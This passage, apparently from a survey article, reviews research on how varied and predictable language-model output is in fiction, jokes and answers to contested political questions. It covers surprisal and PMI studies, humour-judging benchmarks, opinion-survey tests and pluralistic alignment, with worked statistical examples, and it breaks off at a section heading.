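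The figures show how strongly a model's variety depends on its settings, which has little to do with what the model knows. A developer who always used one setting would get an epistemic share of zero without teaching the model anything, and a developer who tried more extreme temperatures would probably get a higher share. Gemma's share of 72% therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the variation in its stories comes from ignorance.

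### Uncertainty as a merit in fiction

Sui starts from literary theory. In 1817 Keats praised writers who could remain "in uncertainties, Mysteries, doubts" without reaching for facts. The philosopher Roman Ingarden argued that every literary work leaves some things undefined, which readers must fill in. The critic Wolfgang Iser held that these gaps draw readers into a story. William Empson and Cleanth Brooks valued poems that sustain conflicting meanings and lose something in summary. Umberto Eco connected mathematical entropy with a work's openness to several readings.

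Sui distinguishes the destructive ambiguity of a wrong medical dosage from the constructive ambiguity of an unresolved story, and argues that current training suppresses both. On this view, training that makes a model clear and predictable could make it worse at writing novels.

However, a reader's uncertainty about what a story means is different from uncertainty about its next word. The sentence "He had not lit the lamp" uses ordinary words, but a reader may wonder whether the lighthouse keeper forgot or meant to wreck a ship. A random string of words is very hard to predict and means nothing. Sui acknowledges that measurements of individual tokens cannot distinguish constructive ambiguity from text that simply has a low probability under the model.

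### How predictable is a published sentence?

Sui's experiment used short stories from *The New Yorker* and stories skilled writers wrote in workshops. At each point in a story, a model read the text so far and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then assigned probabilities to its own continuation and to the author's sentence. Sui tested 28 open models, counting base and post-trained versions separately.

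The basic measure is surprisal:

surprisal of a token = −log p(token, given everything before it).

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.00. The surprisal of a sentence is the average over its tokens.

The models' surprisal was between 2.03 and 3.90 times as high for human sentences as for their own. The post-trained version of Gemma-3-4B had the highest ratio. On *New Yorker* stories, its average surprisal was about 0.76 for its own sentences and about 3.0 for the authors'. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.47 and 0.05.

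Surprisal is high for rare words even when they are not creative, so Sui also used pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much the earlier story helps to predict a sentence:

PMI = average of [log p(token, given the story and the sentence so far) − log p(token, given only the sentence so far)].

Suppose the word "lamp" has a probability of 0.4 after the opening of the lighthouse story but 0.1 without it. Its contribution to the sentence's PMI is log(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39. The PMI is high when the story makes the sentence much easier to predict and near zero when the story helps little.

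Human sentences had a lower PMI than the models' sentences in every case, by 1.44 to 2.60. This means the earlier story raised the typical probability of the models' words by a factor 4 to 13 times as large as the factor for the human writers' words.

### The effect of post-training, and the link with quality

Most post-trained models had a wider gap than their base versions. Sui compared eleven pairs of base and post-trained models on both collections, and the surprisal ratio rose significantly after post-training in 18 of the 22 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, whose own sentences became slightly less predictable. The increase was smaller in larger models. On *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rose by 0.83 for OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters but by 0.16 with 32 billion.

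The ratio can rise because the model predicts its own sentences better or because it predicts literary fiction worse. Both happened in Gemma-3-4B after post-training. The average surprisal of the model's own sentences fell from 1.14 to 0.76, while that of the human writers' sentences rose from about 2.5 to 3.0.

Sui repeated the test on amateur stories, student essays and news. The surprisal ratios were similar, at 3.11, 3.07 and 3.31, but the PMI gap was wider for stories, at 2.15 compared with about 1.7 for the others. So the lower surprisal seems to be a general feature of text that these models score themselves, while the dependence on earlier text is stronger in fiction.

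Sui measured quality with a reward model trained on experts' preferences between passages. Quality scores rose slightly with surprisal. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model sentences, and it was only 0.02 for the human sentences in *The New Yorker*. In the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sui writes that uncertainty "strongly correlates to writing quality", but these correlations are too weak to support that claim.

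Sui replies that the correlation has the same direction across models and that quality depends on many other things. The near-zero result for *The New Yorker* could mean that these stories are already about as unpredictable as they should be. These points are reasonable, but for human text the consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 28 models scored the same sentences and so were not 28 independent tests.

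### Does a model simply favour its own sentences?

A model samples sentences from its own probabilities, so it tends to assign them higher probability than sentences written by people. The human sentences would therefore have higher surprisal under the model even if the human writers were no more varied than the model.

Suppose a model continues the lighthouse story with a storm 90% of the time and a letter 10% of the time. If we treat each continuation as a single choice, the average surprisal of the model's own choices is 0.33. Now suppose every human writer chooses the letter. Their choices don't vary, but each has a surprisal of 2.30 under the model, seven times as high.

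In the formula from the factual questions, the average surprisal of human text is the entropy of human writing plus the divergence between human writing and the model. The divergence is zero for the model's own samples, so a ratio of 2 to 4 could come from varied human writing, a model that predicts human writing badly, or both.

Sui has two replies. The first is that PMI cancels the advantage, because it subtracts the probability of the same words without the story. But PMI cancels only part of it. The model sampled its sentence from its probabilities given the story, so the sentence is typical of those probabilities but not of the ones without the story. This makes the PMI of the model's own samples positive on average, by construction.

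The other reply is an experiment in which Sui had a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, score sentences from four post-trained models and the matching human sentences. Human sentences were still harder to predict than those of every model tested, but the surprisal ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16.

The gap in PMI held up better than the gap in surprisal. On *New Yorker* stories, human sentences scored 1.31 and the models' sentences scored between 1.73 and 1.93, a gap of 0.42 to 0.62. When the same four models scored themselves, the gaps were 1.56 to 2.20. Sui accepts that a substantial part of the original surprisal gap reflected each model's familiarity with its own output, and treats PMI as the main evidence.

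Llama may still give better scores to text from other language models because they have similar styles. The experiment also included no base models, so the base models' ratios of just over 2 could be mostly or entirely an effect of self-scoring.

Even with a perfect scoring model, this would not measure human variety, because each story has only one published next sentence and we don't know what other writers would have written at the same point. An editor may also have chosen the story because it was unusual. Sui's results show that professional authors' sentences follow less predictably from what came before, but Giulianelli and colleagues measured how much human writers vary when continuing the same text.

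### A test with newer models

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) again used several stories per prompt, with models that were current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected two human stories for each of 44 Reddit prompts. To limit copying, they used only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models each wrote two stories for every prompt.

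The researchers asked which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story, instead of measuring a distance. Human annotators judged 100 of these comparisons and agreed 86% of the time. When one model wrote the reference story, and a person and a second model wrote the candidates, the annotators chose the second model's story as closer 91% of the time.

For the full set of 53,240 comparisons, GPT-5 broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and the researchers compared embeddings of these parts. The results agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. Most of the larger models' stories matched another story by the same model in 80 to 90% of comparisons. When a human reference story was compared with one human story and one model story, the human story was closer to it only 30.8% of the time.

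A person's story can resemble a model's more than another person's if the model's story is close to the average of the human ones. If human stories were spread evenly around a circle with the model's story at the centre, each would be closer to the model's story than to two-thirds of the other human stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise suggest that the leading models converge on a "mean" story, which is close to many human stories but lacks what makes them different from one another.

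This study also helps address the concern about comparing one model with many people. Stories from different models resembled each other more than they resembled human stories, although ten models should differ roughly as much as ten people do if each model counts as a single writer.

The percentages depend on which models are compared, so they do not measure how much variety a model lacks. The human sample is also limited to stories of 200 to 300 words that were popular with forum users. Another 2026 benchmark, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, also uses several human stories per prompt as its baseline. It keeps duplicates because repetition among people is part of what it compares.

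Model stories look more human in their mix of characters. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that when a prompt specified the genre, models and people used many character types in similar proportions, although models more often gave characters a completed ending. Plots could still be repetitive, because a model could use heroes and villains as often as people do overall and still write the same story whenever it receives the same prompt.

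### How far the findings can be reconciled

The results seem to conflict on whether models vary more or less than people, but the studies tested different models and measured different things.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giulianelli and colleagues | GPT-2, trained on forum stories | Distances within sets of human and model stories | Slightly more variety than people, mainly in grammar |
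| Garces Arias and colleagues | Four models, up to 8 billion parameters | Shapes built from amounts of variety | A poor match, direction unclear |
| Sui | 28 open models, up to 32 billion parameters | Predictability of one published sentence and one model sentence | Human sentences less predictable |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Ten models, including leading ones from early 2026 | Which of two plots is closer to a third | Less variety than people |

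The age of the models probably explains part of the difference. GPT-2's stories often became incoherent, which can raise a measure of variety. Newer models are far more coherent, so less of their variety comes from errors. But GPT-2's stories were only about as varied in meaning as people's, and less varied at a low temperature, so it would be an exaggeration to say that models went from far too varied to far too uniform.

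Post-training is another likely cause. Sui's comparisons of base and post-trained versions support this, as do some of Thennal D K and Hatzel's results. They tested one small model, OLMo 3, after successive stages of post-training, and its stories were least alike after the first stage, before training on human preferences. They left out the base model because it could not write coherent stories. None of these four studies compared the base and post-trained versions of a leading model by measuring how much many stories from the same prompt varied. The causes of repetitive output and its remedies come up again with the Infinity-Chat study.

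The choice of measure matters too. Embedding distance reflects differences in topic and style as well as plot. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human evaluators rated the variety of sets of five stories, and embedding distance matched their ratings less well than a measure trained for the purpose did. The researchers suspect that evaluators also gave lower variety ratings to sets of badly written stories.

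Readers do not always want more variety, either. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) describes a small poetry contest in which a base model wrote the most original poems every time, but post-trained models wrote the most pleasant ones. Giulianelli and colleagues also allow that the best amount of variety for some applications differs from the human amount. Someone who wants ten ideas for a lighthouse story may want more variety than ten forum users would provide, while someone continuing a half-finished novel may want much less.

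## Jokes: telling them and judging them

Jokes are much shorter than stories, so researchers can collect a thousand from a model and count the exact repeats to measure how varied its writing is. They can also ask a model to pick the funniest of several jokes and compare its choice with a person's. People often disagree about what is funny, so the result depends partly on how much they agree.

### One chatbot and 25 jokes

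In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) sent OpenAI's ChatGPT about a thousand requests for a joke, a few months after its release. They used ten wordings and started a new conversation for each request, so that one joke could not influence the next. One wording sometimes produced several jokes at once, which brought the total to 1,008.

Only 348 of the replies were different texts, and 128 once the researchers had removed opening remarks and differences in formatting. They then grouped versions of the same pun. The 25 most frequent jokes made up just over 90% of the total. The paper gives the number as 917 in one place and 909 in another, which is 91.0% or 90.2%. These were the five most common:

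| Joke | Times told |
|---|---|
| A scarecrow wins an award for being outstanding in his field | 140 |
| A tomato turns red because it sees the salad dressing | 122 |
| A maths book is sad because it has too many problems | 121 |
| Scientists don't trust atoms, which make up everything | 119 |
| A cookie goes to the doctor because it feels crumbly | 79 |

If each joke counts as one outcome, the entropy is at most about 4.7 bits, the same as for an even choice among 26 jokes. With 1,008 different jokes, it would have been almost 10 bits.

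Low entropy is a good sign on a factual question with one answer, but no single joke is the correct one. ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 20 times as often as the one about the chicken crossing the road, so a confidence score based on agreement would be 0.14 for the scarecrow joke and 0.007 for the chicken joke. These scores would measure only how often ChatGPT told each joke, not how likely it is to be right. The repetition is better described as a habit, which ChatGPT probably acquired from its training text, since Jentzsch and Kersting easily found all 25 jokes on the internet in the same words.

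The researchers suspected that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes. They rejected the idea because some jokes came up far more often than others, although software could also draw unevenly from a list. The garbled jokes are better evidence against a list. Twice, ChatGPT combined a pun about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash with one about a man who puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. The result was a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which no one would have put on a list.

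### What newer models tell

The evidence about newer models comes from much smaller samples. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model trained in the usual way on example replies. Four were about a chicken that goes to a séance to get to the other side, three were the atoms joke, and the other three were all different. The entropy is 2.05 bits, compared with 3.32 for ten different jokes. An alternative training method gave a wider range, but some of those jokes made little sense, such as one that warned against putting clothes under trees because of the squirrels.

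*Persona Generators* (2026) found a similar pattern. Jokes from ordinary prompts clustered around a few subjects, such as skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. Jokes written in the voices of many invented characters were more varied.

Different models can also tell the same joke. In the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, three leading models of 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all answered a request for a funny joke with the one about atoms. When the writer asked each model for five more, only one joke came up twice. The models evidently had other jokes available. Verbalized sampling makes use of this by prompting a model for several replies and a probability for each.

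A more specific request can have the same effect. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a headline about the European Union's attempt to regulate AI. One joke was about a website that makes visitors prove they aren't robots, another was about killer robots held up by cookie notices, and the third suggested that an algorithm had written the plan. But when asked to use the words "hammer" and "laptop", Gemini and Claude both joked about a frozen laptop. Two requests are too few to show how much a topic helps.

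A model that repeats itself can still be funny. According to Axios' *AI asks* (2025), nearly 70% of participants in a University of Southern California study rated ChatGPT's jokes funnier than human ones, and about 25% preferred the human jokes. Ratings of individual jokes don't measure repetition, because someone who hears the scarecrow joke for the first time doesn't know the next user will hear it too.

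### What "correct" could mean for a joke

A joke might count as correct if it is well formed. Jentzsch and Kersting called a joke valid if it delivered a punch line. When they asked for a joke about cats, ChatGPT replied that a cat put its paw in the air because it wanted to catch a snowflake. The reply has the question-and-answer form of a joke, but it contains no pun or surprise. Most people would agree that it isn't a valid joke, so a researcher could mark it wrong without asking whether anyone found it funny.

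*Correct* could also mean that someone has understood the joke. The atoms joke depends on two meanings of "make up", to constitute and to invent, and an explanation that misses either one is wrong whether or not the reader finds the joke funny. ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but invented explanations for jokes that had no punch line. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested models' explanations of 600 jokes of four types, from traditional puns to topical jokes, and found that no leading model of the time was reliable on every type.

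The hardest standard is that a joke should be funny to its audience. The grading instructions in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tell a model judge to give each joke three separate scores from 0 to 5, for relevance to the topic, use of a comic device such as a pun or exaggeration, and how funny it is. An accountant and a ten-year-old might both give the scarecrow joke full marks for its pun, even if only the ten-year-old finds it funny.

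### Picking the funniest of ten cards

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had played an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game of rude and absurd jokes. In each round, a player saw a sentence with a blank and chose the funniest of ten cards to fill it. The researchers removed rounds that took less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, then drew 4,947 of the rest at random. They gave the same choices to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

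| Comparison | Rounds with the same choice |
|---|---|
| Random choice and player | 10% |
| Model and player | 13–18% |
| Most popular card and player | 19.1% |
| Statistical model trained on players' choices, and player | 19.8% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
| The same model, twice | 50–63% |

All five models did better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the players most often. But none did as well as a rule that ignored the sentence and picked whichever card had the best record in about 84,000 other rounds. The rule had an advantage because those rounds showed which cards this audience tends to like, while the models had to guess.

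### Why the best possible score is unknown

No one knows what a good score would be, so a score of 18% isn't necessarily a failure. Each round records only one player's choice, so the data don't show how often a second player would have chosen the same card.

Suppose that 28% of players would pick the favourite card in a round and 8% would pick each of the other nine. A model that always picked the favourite would match a randomly chosen player 28% of the time, and nothing could do better without knowing something about the player. Two randomly chosen players would agree with each other even less often:

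0.28² + 9 × 0.08² = 0.136, or 13.6%.

In that case, a model that scored 14% would agree with a player about as often as another player does. If players agree much more often than this, 18% is a poor result. The data show only that the highest possible score is at least about 20%, because the statistical model reached it.

Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. Part of their evidence is that the models agree with each other more than with the players. This is weak evidence, because in the example, two models that always picked the players' favourite would always agree with each other but match only 28% of the players.

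The subjects of the cards are better evidence. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose jokes about bodies 31 to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for the players. All five chose cards about politics and society about half as often as the players did, and cards about identity even less often. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage the offensive humour the game rewards. This could explain why the models avoided politics and identity, but four of them also chose sexual jokes more often than the players did.

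Card order also affected the models' choices, with DeepSeek-V3.2 favouring the third card and Grok 4 the last. A formula that ignored the sentence and used only the cards' positions and topics predicted 36% of Grok's choices and 17% of GPT-5.2's. But position can't easily explain why different models agreed, because the researchers compared them across runs with different card orders. A shared preference for certain topics is a more plausible reason.

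The repeated rounds also show why a model's agreement with itself shouldn't be treated as confidence. Grok 4 made the same choice twice in 63% of rounds, but no model matched the player in more than 18%, so 63% would overstate its chance of predicting what a player would find funny.

### What an average rating hides

*The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest provides some information that the card game lacks, because many readers rate each caption. Researchers can see how much readers disagree and how well one group's ratings predict another's.

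Fettach and colleagues describe two earlier projects that used the contest. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) asked models to match captions to cartoons and to rank captions by how funny they were. The models were much worse than people at the ranking. A later project collected 250 million ratings and again found that models and people ranked captions differently.

If researchers reduce the ratings to an average, they lose much of this information. Suppose ten readers rate each of two captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny):

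| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Caption B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.79 |

Caption A mildly amuses nearly everyone, while four readers love caption B and four dislike it. The editor of an office newsletter might prefer A, but a comedian who wants a loyal following might prefer B. A reward model trained only on the average ratings would score the captions equally.

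Asking readers to choose between the captions doesn't solve the problem. If readers' ratings of the two captions are independent, 44% of readers will rate A higher, 44% will rate B higher, and 12% will rate them the same, so the vote is tied, as the averages are.

One remedy is to predict the disagreement itself. For *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts, then asked competitors to predict which texts' humour ratings would vary widely. This was harder than predicting whether a text was humorous.

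*Crossing the Line* (Meaney, 2020) proposed recording details such as raters' ages so that researchers could compare groups instead of averaging everyone together. Fettach and colleagues later tried something similar with the 824 card players they could identify. They found no clear sign that the models matched some groups better than others, but they had too few players to detect small differences.

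### A contest decided by readers' votes

The largest recent test of joke writing was a task at SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Under the rules in SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), systems had to write a joke in English, Spanish or Chinese that either used two rarely combined words or related to a news headline. The organisers chose these constraints to make it hard to reuse jokes from the web, so a system that knew only the scarecrow and atoms jokes would have done badly. In another part of the competition, systems had to write captions for moving images.

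The organisers did not write model answers. Readers saw two jokes for the same prompt and picked the funnier one. As MWAHAHA's *Results* explains, the votes came from internet volunteers and paid annotators, and the organisers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn them into ratings. On the usual scale, the model estimates the chance that system A beats system B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

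where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 41 points gives about 0.56. A rating therefore measures how often voters prefer a system's jokes to its rivals', not how funny those jokes are on any absolute scale.

*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams took part in the final evaluation. The organisers also entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems did no better than it, or led by too little to rule out chance. One English entry had rated clearly higher than the simple system in a trial round, at 1282 against 1096 (organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase*, 2025), but no entry did so in the final.

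The organisers gave two systems the same rank when they couldn't tell them apart statistically, so the tie does not prove that the systems were equally good. More votes might have separated them. Still, the tie suggests that much of the extra machinery helped only a little with these readers.

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. For each prompt, it generated 50 candidate jokes, removed near-duplicates and predicted which one readers would prefer. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that choosing a joke for a particular audience is now harder than writing plausible candidates. The contest offers limited support for this view, because a system that used only simple prompts tied with theirs in English.

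Their tests of the predictor show how much the source of the votes matters. They trained versions of it on jokes rated by Reddit users, by paid assessors and by visitors to a joke-comparison site. Guessing would get 50% of comparisons right. The Reddit version got 83% right on Reddit but only 52% and 51% on the other two collections. The version trained on the paid assessors' choices did better on the collections it wasn't trained on, getting 72% on Reddit and 66% on the comparison site.

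Tikhonov and Ivanov take this as evidence that some preferences are shared across audiences and others are specific to one community. But the collections contained different kinds of joke, so the results don't separate differences in taste from differences in material. For the comparison site, the researchers left out pairs that visitors had marked as both good or both bad, so the 77% accuracy they report there applies only to pairs where the visitor preferred one joke.

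### Training on a judge's preferences

If people can at least say which of two jokes they prefer, training a model on many such choices might make it funnier. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) tested a version of this idea in which a model judge made the choices.

The researchers had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts in six comic styles, including cynicism, absurdism and wordplay. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B compared the jokes in pairs and ranked them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt, then tried two ways of training it further on Llama's preferences.

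One was direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred joke more likely relative to a rejected one. It barely changed the rating, which went from 1128 to 1124 on a test of 400 prompts judged by Llama, and from 1132 to 1138 when Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B was the judge. The other method weighted each joke by how far its score was above or below the average for its prompt, and it lowered the rating to 1071 under Llama. Ajayi and Mitra attribute this to a few high scores that raised the average and left most jokes below it, so that the training discouraged weak jokes more than it reinforced strong ones.

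They conclude that good training examples matter more than preference training. That is fair for their setup, but the first stage had already used Llama's preferences to select the ten best jokes. The experiment shows that using the same preferences again brought no consistent gain, but not whether preferences from people would have helped.

The judge's preferences may also be a poor guide to people's. Three people compared 60 pairs of these jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. Llama agreed with the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra call Llama's result well above chance.

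A second paper by the same researchers, *HumorRank* (2026), uses these judges to rank nine models. Llama and Qwen picked the same winner in 82.9% of 25,200 comparisons and produced very similar rankings, with GPT-5 first. To compare the two judges with people, the researchers had three annotators judge 90 pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.416 among the three people and 0.505 between the two judges. Adding Llama to the human group barely changed alpha, which the researchers take as support for using Llama as a judge.

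An alpha of 0.416 looks like moderate agreement, but the way they calculated it makes it hard to interpret. They recorded the name of the model whose joke each person preferred. If all nine models won equally often, the formula would expect two people choosing at random to name the same model 11% of the time. But each pair contained jokes by only two models, so people tossing coins would name the same one 50% of the time. Their alpha would be

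(0.50 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.44.

The figure would be somewhat lower if some models won more often than others. The three annotators may therefore have agreed little more than they would by chance. The rankings are good evidence that Llama and Qwen prefer similar jokes, but weak evidence that people would rank the nine models in the same order.

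## Contested political and social questions

A joke only has to amuse its audience, but a political question has facts behind it as well as values. One paragraph in reply can be right about the facts, wrong about what people think, and neither right nor wrong in its conclusion. Suppose a user asks a model about capping rents in their city. The user might mean any of three things:

- **What do people think?** A survey of residents can answer this.
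- **What are the facts behind the dispute?** Housing statistics and studies of other cities can answer much of this.
- **What do you think?** No survey or statistic can show that the answer is correct.

### Which parts of a reply can be wrong

A model may answer all three questions at once, so it helps to take the reply apart. These sentences could all appear in one reply about rent caps:

| Part of the reply | How to check it |
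|---|---|
| "Rents here rose 8% last year." | Look up the official figures |
| "About half of residents support a cap." | Look at a good survey |
| "Opponents say a cap would discourage building." | Ask opponents whether this is their argument |
| "A cap would reduce building." | Compare studies of other caps, which may disagree |
| "Tenants' security matters more than owners' freedom to set rents." | Nothing to check it against |

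The claim about building is factual, but the evidence may not settle it, so a model that states it flatly could be overconfident even if the claim later proves true. The last sentence is a value judgement. A reader can fault it for relying on a false figure or conflicting with something else in the reply, but giving more weight to owners' freedom doesn't reveal an error.

Confidence scores based on whole replies mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about opinions. If a model's replies differ on how much rents rose last year, that is a sign of error, unlike differences over whether to cap rents. Splitting each reply into claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, would let a developer measure agreement on the figures alone.

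Asking a model "What do you think?" also assumes that it has a view to report. Researchers have tried to test this assumption by giving models questionnaires written for people.

### Opinion surveys as a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, introduced OpinionQA, a test made of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. The researchers showed a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had picked each option.

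They used the Wasserstein distance W, as in the first story study, but counted it in steps along the answer scale. With N options,

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1).

Suppose 30% of residents strongly support a rent cap, 30% somewhat support it, 20% somewhat oppose it and 20% strongly oppose it. A model gives those four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Its answers would have to move an average of 1.2 steps along the scale to match the residents'. The largest possible distance is 3 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1.2/3, or 0.6.

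Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not eliminate the difference.

The score measures resemblance to a population, so a high score doesn't make the model's view correct. Researchers who use it also assume that a model's answers on a form reflect how it would reply to a user. Paul Röttger, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2024 in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people rate how far they agree with 62 statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the quiz's options. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and differently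 again when they could write freely. The answers also depended on how researchers forced the choice and worded the statement.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* reports that models generally score as left-libertarian on political quizzes. This may describe their quiz answers fairly, but a model that agrees with a quiz statement may still give a user a balanced account of both sides.

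Some later work keeps the multiple-choice format but trains models to forecast how people will answer. In 2025, for example, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on the survey answers of demographic groups. Because these forecasts are about what people think, researchers can check them against new surveys. Other researchers, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Polistemics project, grade open-ended replies.

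### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

A model could match a population's answers and still be a poor adviser. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen, Jared Moore and colleagues distinguished three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

- **Overton pluralism**: a single reply presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public finds acceptable.
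- **Steerable pluralism**: the model adopts a particular view when someone asks it to.
- **Distributional pluralism**: over many replies, the model's answers match the spread of answers in a population.

Suppose 60% of residents support a rent cap and 40% oppose it. An Overton pluralist model explains both positions every time. A steerable model writes a landlord's speech when a user asks for one. A distributionally pluralist model answers yes about 60 times if it is asked 100 times for a yes or no.

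These aims suit different uses. A researcher simulating a survey needs the right spread of opinions, but a single user of a distributionally pluralist model would get one opinion picked at random. An Overton pluralist reply is more useful to that person, although someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

The aims also produce very different confidence scores. The distributionally pluralist model's answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, almost the maximum for two options. The Overton pluralist model's replies all mean much the same thing, so their semantic entropy is close to zero. Both models may be working as intended, and the difference in entropy is no guide to how well either can answer factual questions about housing.

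Training can also remove the spread of answers. Suppose 60% of residents would answer yes to a question, and developers reward a model whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen resident. If the model says yes 60% of the time, it will match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always says yes, it will match 60% of the time, so the reward encourages it to drop the minority view. Developers can avoid this by having the model state a probability for each answer and setting the reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the resident's answer. The model then scores best on average by reporting 60% for yes and 40% for no.

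### Divided or undecided?

Even a perfect forecast of the spread of answers doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each torn. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the example of Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In one population, half the viewers see a peaceful river and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. For both populations, the best forecast is 50% contentment and 50% sadness, and it is perfectly calibrated.

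The same can happen with rent caps. Half the residents may be sure that the city should have a cap and half sure that it shouldn't, or everyone may be undecided. In a single survey, both cities would split evenly. A second survey of the same people would tell the cities apart, if people answered afresh instead of repeating themselves to seem consistent:

| | Divided city | Undecided city |
|---|---|---|
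| Yes in the first survey | 50% | 50% |
| Yes both times | 50% | 25% |
| No both times | 50% | 25% |
| Changed their answer | 0% | 50% |

A model's next step should depend on whether the city is divided or undecided. In the divided city, it would help to know whose view the user wants to understand, while residents of the undecided city may need more evidence about what a cap would do.

Li and colleagues use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to measure what a pooled forecast loses. In the divided city, a resident's belief determines their answer, so the loss is one bit per person. In the undecided city, everyone has the same belief, so the loss is zero.

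Knowing a person's demographic group recovers only part of this information. If a person's group affects their answer only through their belief, then

I(answer; belief) = I(answer; group) + I(answer; belief | group).

Suppose the divided city has equal numbers of tenants and owners, and 80% of tenants but only 20% of owners want a rent cap. Knowing whether someone is a tenant removes 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about their view. The other 0.72 bits come from disagreement within each group, which a forecast for each group would miss.

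### Predicting beliefs and how common they are

Li and colleagues developed a training method called Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO). For each question, the model proceeds as follows:

1. It writes a list of up to four beliefs that people might hold. For each one, it estimates how common the belief is and which groups tend to hold it.
2. It predicts how people with each belief would answer.
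3. It combines these predictions, weighted by how common the beliefs are, into a forecast for the whole population.

During training, the researchers compare the forecast with real people's answers. They know each person's answer and group but not the person's belief, so they use Bayes' rule to divide the credit for an answer among the beliefs that could have produced it:

credit to a belief = (share of people with the belief × chance that a holder is in this group × chance that a holder gives this answer) / (the same product, summed over all beliefs).

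Suppose the model lists two equally common beliefs about rent caps. It predicts that 70% of people with belief A are tenants and 90% of people with belief A would say yes. For belief B, the figures are 40% and 20%. If a tenant says yes, the products are 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. Belief A therefore gets 89% of the credit, and this tenant's answer mainly affects what the model learns about people who hold A.

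The model gets a higher reward when its whole list predicts people's answers and groups well. Each belief on the list reduces the reward slightly. A model may never produce a rare belief, so during training it also writes some lists after seeing four people's answers. A belief held by 10% of people has a 34% chance of appearing in a sample of four. The researchers score these lists on four other people's answers, so copying the ones the model saw does not raise its reward. After training, the model writes its list from the question alone.

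### How well the method works

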